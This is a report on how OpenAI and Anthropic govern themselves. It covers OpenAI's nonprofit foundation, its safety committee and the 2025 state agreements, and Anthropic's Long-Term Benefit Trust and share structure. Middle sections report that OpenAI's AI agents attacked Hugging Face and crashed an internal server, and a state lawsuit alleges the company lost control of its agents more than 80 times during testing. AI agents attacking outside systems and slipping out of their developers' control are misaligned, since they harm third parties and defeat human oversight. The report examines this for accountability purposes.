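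But the directors could not run the company without its staff. Brockman resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed. The board told employees little about its reasons. Its first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, sided with Altman, so on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, an outside technology executive. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. The signers included Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

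Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft made the threat believable by promising every one of them a job. Such a threat is usually hard to believe, because 700 people can't easily find good jobs together. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. The signatures don't show how many people signed for money and how many out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board.

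According to the letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They may have been legally right, since a nonprofit's directors are responsible for its purpose, not for the survival of a subsidiary. But although the directors had full authority over OpenAI, they could not control where its staff worked next. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue the same research at a company with no body responsible for protecting the mission.

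Late on Tuesday the board gave way and agreed to reinstate Altman. In return, he accepted an outside investigation and did not immediately regain his board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever quit the company in May 2024 and Murati that September. Of the four directors who dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo is still on the board.

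The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the board tried to stop a dangerous model. However, Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

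In a deposition for a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, Sutskever said he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman, relying largely on material from Murati. He also said the remaining directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend.

### The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, pressed OpenAI to change this first plan. In October 2025, they let the restructuring go ahead on conditions that OpenAI accepted. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version of those conditions.

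| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Only the Foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
| 7 | The company needs the Foundation's written consent for major changes to its charter, ownership or voting shares | No known breach |
| 8 | The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the charter; critics doubt that the company complies |
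| 9 | The SSC has an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions | The contract is not public |
| 10 | The SSC's chair stays off the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives its information | Zico Kolter is chair |
| 11 | The SSC can halt a release even if the model is within the company's risk thresholds | Two formal requests for delay |
| 14 | A second Foundation director stays off the company's board | Paul Christiano, since September 2026 |
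| 17 | The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year | No known report |
| 19 | The Foundation gives the state 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes | No known occasion for notice |

Critics told CalMatters, in a story carried by LAist, that the company could still end up in charge of the nonprofit. Paragraphs 2 and 7 make it hard for investors to bring this about by voting. Even if others dismiss the company's directors, only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. The Foundation must also consent before the company changes its mission, sells itself or its material assets, or creates most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.

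These rights last only as long as the Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, and paragraph 2 lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The directors could therefore surrender control. They would probably have to notify California first, because paragraph 19 covers any change of control, but the state could not veto the change. It could use the 21-day notice period to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and prepare a lawsuit.

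Not For Private Gain considers paragraph 8 the most important concession. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, other PBC boards can weigh shareholders' interests as they see fit. OpenAI's directors, however, may not consider those interests on safety and security issues, so they cannot justify a risky release by the money it would bring in.

Directors could still justify releasing a model early by citing the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director might sincerely believe that an early release serves humanity, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead, and a court would struggle to distinguish that belief from an interest in revenue. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly mentions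 it. The Delaware Department of Justice reads the mission more broadly, holding that humanity benefits partly through the safe development and distribution of the technology. Another limit is that Paragraph 8 applies to directors, while managers and engineers make most day-to-day safety decisions.

When OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI later added Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and made him chair that September. Altman left the committee the same month, and the committee gained the power to delay releases. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

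Paragraph 11 lets the SSC halt the release of a model even if it falls within the risk thresholds OpenAI sets in its Preparedness Framework. It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. Its oversight covers "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release.

### Who can enforce the agreement

California's attorney general can take a dispute over the state's agreement with OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. The agreement sets no fine for a breach, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for an order or sue under another law. Delaware secured nearly the same commitments, and its attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity.

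The Foundation can enforce its own contracts with the company. If the company ignored the SSC, though, the Foundation could act faster by replacing the company's directors than by suing.

Employees, campaigners and members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so a court would probably not let them enforce it, but they can ask the state to act. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to examine whether the Foundation's governance protects against conflicts of interest and provides independent oversight, though he was not obliged to agree.

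Musk sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. His claims included breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and he sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal as an officer and director, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. The case went to trial in 2026, and Musk lost, as Arroyo noted in *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (2026).

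### How the committee has used its power

The trial produced the best evidence so far that the SSC has influence in practice. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He added that "many other times" its questions or requests for more data before a final review had caused a delay. He said the company had not resisted.

Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee's work. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what OpenAI changed as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee or that it has asked for little. A formal delay could be a request for one more week of tests or for three more months.

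Still, two delays without a crisis are an improvement on 2023, when the board put the whole company at risk by dismissing Altman, and staff and investors united against the board. Holding back one model for a few weeks risks far less and gives nobody much reason to resign. The committee can also delay a release by asking questions, without openly confronting the chief executive.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less reassuring picture of the nonprofit's role. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the oversight OpenAI promised the two states. Because the question was about research staff, Taylor may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole job. But he leads the board that is supposed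 to check the company's safety decisions, and he described safety as the company's responsibility.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's employees faced several safety decisions in the weeks before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. The company repaired the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

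Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC heard about any of this at the time. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose when it told the committee and what the committee did. The public record of the SSC's involvement starts after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the committee was overseeing its review. The company had also imposed strict controls that slowed its research, and was regularly briefing the committee on them. A week later, it promised to discuss the results with the committee and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not say whether the committee had ordered any of the controls or only heard about them.

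The committee could have missed the warnings even if the company followed the agreement. Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair, Kolter, receives what the company shares with its own board. If managers never told that board about the events of June and early July, the paragraph gave Kolter no right to hear of them. The committee may have wider rights to information under its contract or the 2024 resolution, but neither is public.

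The committee's power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because one of the models was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee would have needed to know about the tests and require changes to them, such as better monitoring.

InfoCom reported in September that the safety committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, which the company had deployed the week before. By then Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about what he thought of the company's approach.

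California Attorney General Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

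OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesman Drew Pusateri also described "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity". OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from their instructions. It promised to keep working constructively with the attorney general. OpenAI's response does not show what the SSC knew before the attack.

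OpenAI and the California Attorney General disagree about how open the company has been. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. In the 2025 agreement, the company had promised quarterly meetings between its senior staff and the attorney general's office, and timely information about its operations. If the state's account is right, even a regulator with subpoena power remained poorly informed despite those meetings. The lawsuit may reveal more, because the state can demand documents from both the Foundation and the company.

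### Overlapping boards and part-time oversight

When Not For Private Gain published its concerns in September, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so nine directors were overseeing decisions they had taken part in. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, lead Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

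The Musk case revealed further conflicts of interest. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held stakes. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested. Recusal can address a conflict over one contract, but it works less well for a conflict over how fast OpenAI should grow, because that question affects nearly every decision a board makes about safety.

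The OpenAI Foundation filled the second independent seat on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. It appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Paragraph 14 calls for a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025, but Delaware's version only requires two directors who don't sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment meets the requirement but suspects that OpenAI made it for publicity.

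Christiano's views on AI risk make him an unusual choice if OpenAI wanted only a reassuring name. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at roughly 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and said he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors took the problem. The state's complaint against OpenAI quotes his warning of "a meaningful risk" of losing control and attributes it to current and former employees.

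His appointment strengthens the committee more than the full board. The Foundation now has 11 directors, so a majority needs six votes. To replace the company's board, Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade at least four directors who also sit on that board. One well-informed member can make a bigger difference on the much smaller SSC, especially in deciding which questions to ask before a release.

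The committee's members are all part-time. Christiano also has his government post, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. In September, Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. The Foundation's first full-time employees had arrived only that March, and it still had no chief executive.

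The Foundation has the means to fix this. Under paragraph 13 of the agreement, the company must provide the staff and other resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. So if the SSC lacks staff, it may be because the Foundation hasn't asked for them. But most of the people who would make that request also sit on the company's board, which would have to pay for it.

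OpenAI has also never publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter, though both the directors' duty under paragraph 8 and the committee's approval right depend on that phrase. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The same question applies to the decision to resume cybersecurity tests on 7 July. If managers decide which questions fall within the committee's remit, they can avoid needing its approval without overruling it.

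### The first annual report and the share sale

OpenAI could answer many of these questions in its first annual report under paragraph 17. The agreement gives no exact deadline, but OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and does not appear to have published a report by early December 2026. The promise of a public yearly report goes further than Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report only every two years, and only to its shareholders. However, OpenAI decides what the report includes. Not For Private Gain has asked for the text of the SSC's approval right, the dates and reasons for its delays, and figures for the staff and money it receives.

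OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. It filed paperwork in June 2026 and now expects to list in 2027, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not end automatically when the company lists. The Foundation must consent if the listing requires a new class of shares that vote on directors or weakens the Foundation's own shares. In the second case, it must notify California. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contract will also remain in force after the listing.

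A stock market listing could make it easier for OpenAI's small shareholders to sue. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% would cost $25 billion, which is 12,500 times the $2 million threshold. It is uncertain whether this right would cover the special duty in paragraph 8, and investors could also use it to complain that the directors were too cautious.

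The Foundation would also face more pressure not to use its strongest power. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion privately before it lists, and many employees own shares. If the directors dismissed the chief executive shortly before the listing, they could put employees' money at risk, as the board did in 2023 with a much smaller share sale.

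## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have?

The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is to choose directors. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no known right to hold back a model. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust can fill only three of the board's seven seats without the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control.

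### The trust as Anthropic founded it

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to choose a director until 2023, so the company used the time to look for weaknesses in the design, then replaced the committee with the trust.

The LTBT is a "purpose trust", whose trustees must pursue a stated aim, in this case the same one as Anthropic's stated public benefit. In an ordinary trust, trustees instead look after property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them.

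The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. According to Morley and colleagues, who helped to design the trust, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, before choosing a successor. Amodei can therefore comment on the people who will oversee him, but cannot veto them.

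Anthropic gave the trust a special class of shares, Class T, with the right to elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, then three as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased in this right because it wanted time to correct mistakes and thought young companies worked better with fewer people to satisfy.

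Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare decisions with extreme consequences and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business. For instance, it wanted them to make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic now has five classes of shares, which separate ownership from control.

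| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in the company's value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The LTBT | Electing and removing certain directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |
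| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Class F is a single share whose weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% even if Anthropic issues more Class A shares, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explained. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority usually decides, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A shares after the offering, so four people with less than 13% of those shares can decide any general vote. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders.

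Founder control can end if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. This starts a 450-day transition period, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would keep its right to elect directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the others.

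KSL reported that the board would then split into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover. Shareholders at other companies spent years trying to abolish this arrangement through advisory proposals.

### Three seats or four

Under Anthropic's prospectus, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Shareholders elect another three, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Accounts of the trust usually describe it as electing a majority of the board, but that majority depends on the seventh seat.

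Neither the trust nor the founders can therefore fill the deciding seat alone. If they disagreed, each could replace its own three directors, but the seventh, whom both had once accepted, would hold the deciding vote. If that seat were empty and they couldn't agree on anyone to fill it, the board could split three to three.

This also limits the trust's indirect power over the chief executive, whom only the board can dismiss. Dismissal would normally take four votes on a full board of seven. The trust could elect three directors who wanted to dismiss Amodei, but they would still have to persuade the seventh director or one of the founders' three. The trustees cannot instruct the directors they choose, so those directors might also change their minds after studying the matter.

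During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said it could in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The 2026 rules make Israel's answer more convincing than it was in 2023, because the trust cannot form a majority if the founders unite against it, but the rules would obstruct a justified dismissal as much as a rash one.

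The trustees would find it even harder to stop the release of a particular model. If they learned that Anthropic was about to release one they considered dangerous, they could advise the managers to wait, which is part of their role, and urge the directors to step in. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace three of them and hope that a fourth agreed with the new directors, but the company could easily release the model before the trustees had finished.

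The trustees also might not learn of the release in time. The trust has a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but it is unclear whether an ordinary model release counts. One known notice period comes from an older version of the company's charter, which required Anthropic to give the trust five days' warning before selling or transferring shares with at least half of the votes.

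### How the trust has used its power

The trust's best documented use of its power is appointing directors, which it has done slowly. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. From November 2024, the trust had the right to elect three of the five directors. Anthropic did not announce that trust-appointed directors were a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven members.

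For about 17 months, the trust could have had a majority on the board but did not. Perhaps the trustees took their time to find good people, or saw no urgent need. Whatever the reason, fewer directors chosen by the trust were there to ask questions about releases during that period.

Anthropic also left it unclear which four directors it was counting. It had identified Kreps, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as the trust's choices. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the public record in 2026, first thought the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, but later decided Daniela Amodei was more likely. If she was the fourth, the majority meant to hold Anthropic's managers to account included the company's president. Her selection would also fit the condition on the seventh seat, since the founders would readily consent to a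 fellow founder.

The trust's appointees lost their majority on 22 May, less than six weeks after Anthropic announced it, when Kreps left the board and they were left with three of six seats. The shareholdings disclosed for the November offering cover only six people known to be directors, so Kreps's seat may still have been empty when the company listed.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Liddell. Both come from outside the company, and Narasimhan, as a drug company's chief executive, has some experience deciding whether a product is safe enough to sell. But neither has a background in AI research, and the committee is not publicly known to have any power of its own to delay a release.

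### Who the trustees are

Two of the first five trustees worked closely on AI risk. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, ran a research group at the time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government. The others were Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah, who led global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson, who led a charity connected to the effective altruism movement.

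Only Shah remains, as chair. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined later, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined in July 2026. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, a former dean of science at Harvard, joined on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was still a trustee when Bernanke joined, but Kingston's later list omits him. Including Stubbs, there are four known trustees for five places.

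None of the four is a specialist in controlling advanced AI. thezvi concluded that the trust looked like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Kingston thought the four covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but the danger of losing control of an AI system less well, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of that danger.

Trustees don't need to be able to inspect a model if they choose directors who can, or who know whom to ask. Bernanke has also run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions in a crisis. But a trustee without technical training relies more on explanations from the company's staff, and the LTBT's right to request information helps only if the trustee knows what to request.

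### Can shareholders overrule the trust?

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The company had not disclosed how large a shareholder majority was needed to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, or who held the votes. If a few big investors had enough votes, they could wait until the trustees did something inconvenient and then remove their powers.

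Later that year, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (ailabwatch) gave the thresholds from Anthropic's Delaware charter. Both ways of meeting them became harder in November 2025.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of all shareholders together | 75% of the general votes | 85% of the general votes |
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the earliest investors' shares and of other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' voting common shares, 50% of the earliest investors' shares and 75% of other voting preferred shares |

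Neither the trust's own shares nor non-voting preferred shares counted. Either route also needed the support of 75% of the board, or six directors on a board of seven, so two directors loyal to the trust could have protected it from a change to the charter.

The founders could have protected it too. Shortly before the listing, each of the seven held between 3.6% and 3.7% of the Class A shares, or about a quarter between them. If their share of the vote was similar, the other shareholders together had about 75%, short of the 85% needed for the first route. Five founders could have blocked that route, but not four, who held slightly less than 15%. Two could have blocked the second route, since the other five held only about 71% of the founders' combined shares.

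Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust. The scholars Fried and Reiter defend this arrangement. It is less clear whether the 85% threshold remained in place after the listing. Libnanews reported only that the final prospectus sets separate conditions for changing the Class T share.

If the threshold did survive, its effect depends on whether the founders' special share counts. Suppose it does. The Class F share supplies 50.1 points, so the founders need another 34.9 from Class A shareholders, who have 49.9 in all:

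(85 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 70%.

The founders' own Class A shares supply about 11 of those points, and the founders would need roughly 61% of the remaining Class A votes. Without the Class F share, nobody can get more than 49.9%. Any four founders could therefore block an attempt to end the trust, no matter how many investors supported it.

If the special share doesn't count, the founders, who have about 22% of the Class A votes, would need 81% of the rest to reach 85%. The other shareholders have less than 78%, so they still couldn't reach 85% without the founders. Blocking a change would take five founders, because four have only about 13%.

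Whether or not Class F counts, the founders can protect the trust from investors but cannot abolish it alone. They need less help to abolish it if Class F counts.

thezvi's reading of the October filing implies a rule more favourable to insiders. It concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would presumably do this through their Class E shares, which vote only on special matters and which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. An employee who had given up a large fortune might be less tempted to weaken the trust for money, but would still work for the managers the trust is supposed to oversee.

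Stein-Perlman's argument therefore looks weaker as a warning about investors. Google and Amazon, which in 2024 seemed most likely to apply pressure, hold shares without ordinary votes, and the public cannot outvote the founders. The trust has also had a majority on the board, though only briefly. Its power over the founders remains in doubt, because they elect three directors, will probably have a veto over a fourth and could take part in any vote to overrule the trust.

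The founders are unusual shareholders because they set up the trust and have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. If they stay as cautious as they say they are, they may never want to overrule it. But the trust was meant to make Anthropic's caution depend less on the intentions of whoever ran the company.

### Who can sue

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue trustees who ignore their duties, so Delaware law allows the trust's founding agreement to name others who can. The LTBT's agreement names Anthropic and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. As Morley and colleagues describe it, the agreement does not give them the power to direct the trustees. Ailabwatch still worried that shareholders could use the right to sue to undermine the trust, and that outsiders could not judge the risk without seeing the agreement.

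Even on the innocent reading, the arrangement is lopsided because the company or its investors could sue trustees for being too strict, while members of the public, who would be most likely to object if trustees were too lenient, have no known right to sue. State attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation to court, but nobody has disclosed a comparable role for them at the LTBT.

Shareholders can also sue Anthropic's directors for failing to balance profit with the public benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the difference this duty makes. Musk offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, whatever they thought of him. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could also have weighed the effect on the public.

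Only shareholders can enforce this duty, and they must meet the same ownership thresholds as at OpenAI. In May 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the required 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. Since the listing, $2 million of shares has been enough, so 200 people with $10,000 each could sue together. The threshold is based on shares owned, not votes, so Google and Amazon could also sue.

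The trust probably could not sue Anthropic's directors by itself if the trustees thought they were neglecting public safety. It holds a single share with no claim on the company's profits or assets, so the share's market value is unlikely to be anywhere near $2 million. The trustees would have to replace the directors or find other shareholders willing to go to court.

The plaintiffs would then have to prove their case, which is much harder than qualifying to bring it. A court will defer to the directors much as it does under the business judgment rule, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. Owning shares is not by itself a conflict of interest. A director who honestly concluded that releasing a risky model would benefit humanity would usually be safe, and even one who got the balance wrong would normally owe no damages, unless the charter provided otherwise.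 The plaintiffs' most useful remedy would be a court order requiring the directors to reconsider a decision, and Delaware courts have little experience with such cases.

Anthropic has prepared for investors who might use the same right to complain that it is too cautious. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of the public benefit, even at a near-term cost to shareholders. Someone who bought shares after reading that would find it hard to persuade a judge that a delayed model was unexpected.

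Gadinis expects the openness that comes with a stock market listing to influence Anthropic as strongly as anything in its legal structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want to keep their confidence. A listed company must report important changes to its charter and board. If the founders weakened the trust, Anthropic would have to disclose it, and the trustees could give their own account.

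## Do boards that guard a mission do too little or too much?

Most critics expect mission guardians to give way to the people a company depends on for money and work. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, accept that this may happen. But they think guardians can also go too far, based mainly on evidence from an ice cream company.

### The case that guardians do too little

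The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to drop the company's costly environmental policy. A shareholder with a few hundred shares can't decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible for it and may sell even if they like the policy. Directors who want to keep control foresee this and drop the policy themselves.

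No bidder could take over OpenAI or Anthropic this way, because ordinary shareholders don't control either company. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that both companies protected themselves against the wrong people. Both pay staff partly in shares, and the large technology companies that supply their computing power are also investors. The note calls these groups "superstakeholders" because they profit from growth as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees with shares gain far more from a successful risky bet than those on a fixed salary, who mostly want the employer to survive, and skilled AI researchers can soon find another job if the bet fails.

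In February 2024 OpenAI's employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had influence through its servers, and Sam Altman once said that losing access to them would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. The note therefore presents the events of November 2023 as the defeat of a board that was too weak, though it describes this reading as speculation.

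One remedy would be to give staff more shares if the company meets safety targets. But whoever measured safety would gain great influence over pay. Also, a researcher whose shares vest in three years has little financial reason to worry about a danger ten years away. A company could also sell cheap debt that turns into shares if it abandons its mission, and use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. According to the note, though, too few investors would probably buy it.

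Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) argue in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* that companies combining profit with a public mission inherit the limits of both businesses and nonprofits. They call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because these directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage (quoted in Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). That description now looks too strong for OpenAI, whose safety committee has twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. But those requests don't show that the committee could win a dispute that threatened the company's growth.

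### The case that they do too much

Fried and Reiter describe guardians as agents without principals, meaning that they act on behalf of others but answer to nobody. A company can measure profit and reward managers for it, but it can't measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians the same way. If investors can't dismiss them either, little restrains the guardians except their own judgment.

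Such guardians may cost investors a fortune and also bring about the opposite of what they intended, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They believe this happened at OpenAI in 2023 and at Ben & Jerry's, the only two companies they know of where guardians could override investors and investors could not remove them.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

The ice cream company Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics when Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought it in 2000. To secure the deal, Unilever agreed to give the subsidiary an eleven-member board with nine independent directors, who chose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. The agreement allowed the mission to evolve, but van den Hoek (2025)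 points out in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* that it gave no guidelines for resolving conflicts.

For two decades the independent directors and Unilever kept their disputes private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Vermont. The directors say Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it would go against the company's mission. They considered suing Unilever at times but did not until 2022.

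The open conflict was over Israel, where Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell the ice cream since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in the settlements. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of their location, so Zinger could not stop selling in the settlements and carry on in Israel. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The independent directors said publicly that this was not their position.

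Several US states with laws against boycotts of Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever shares, and Zinger sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, so that he could permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements.

The independent directors then sued Unilever. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. It later set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. In 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking these promises. Unilever denied the accusation.

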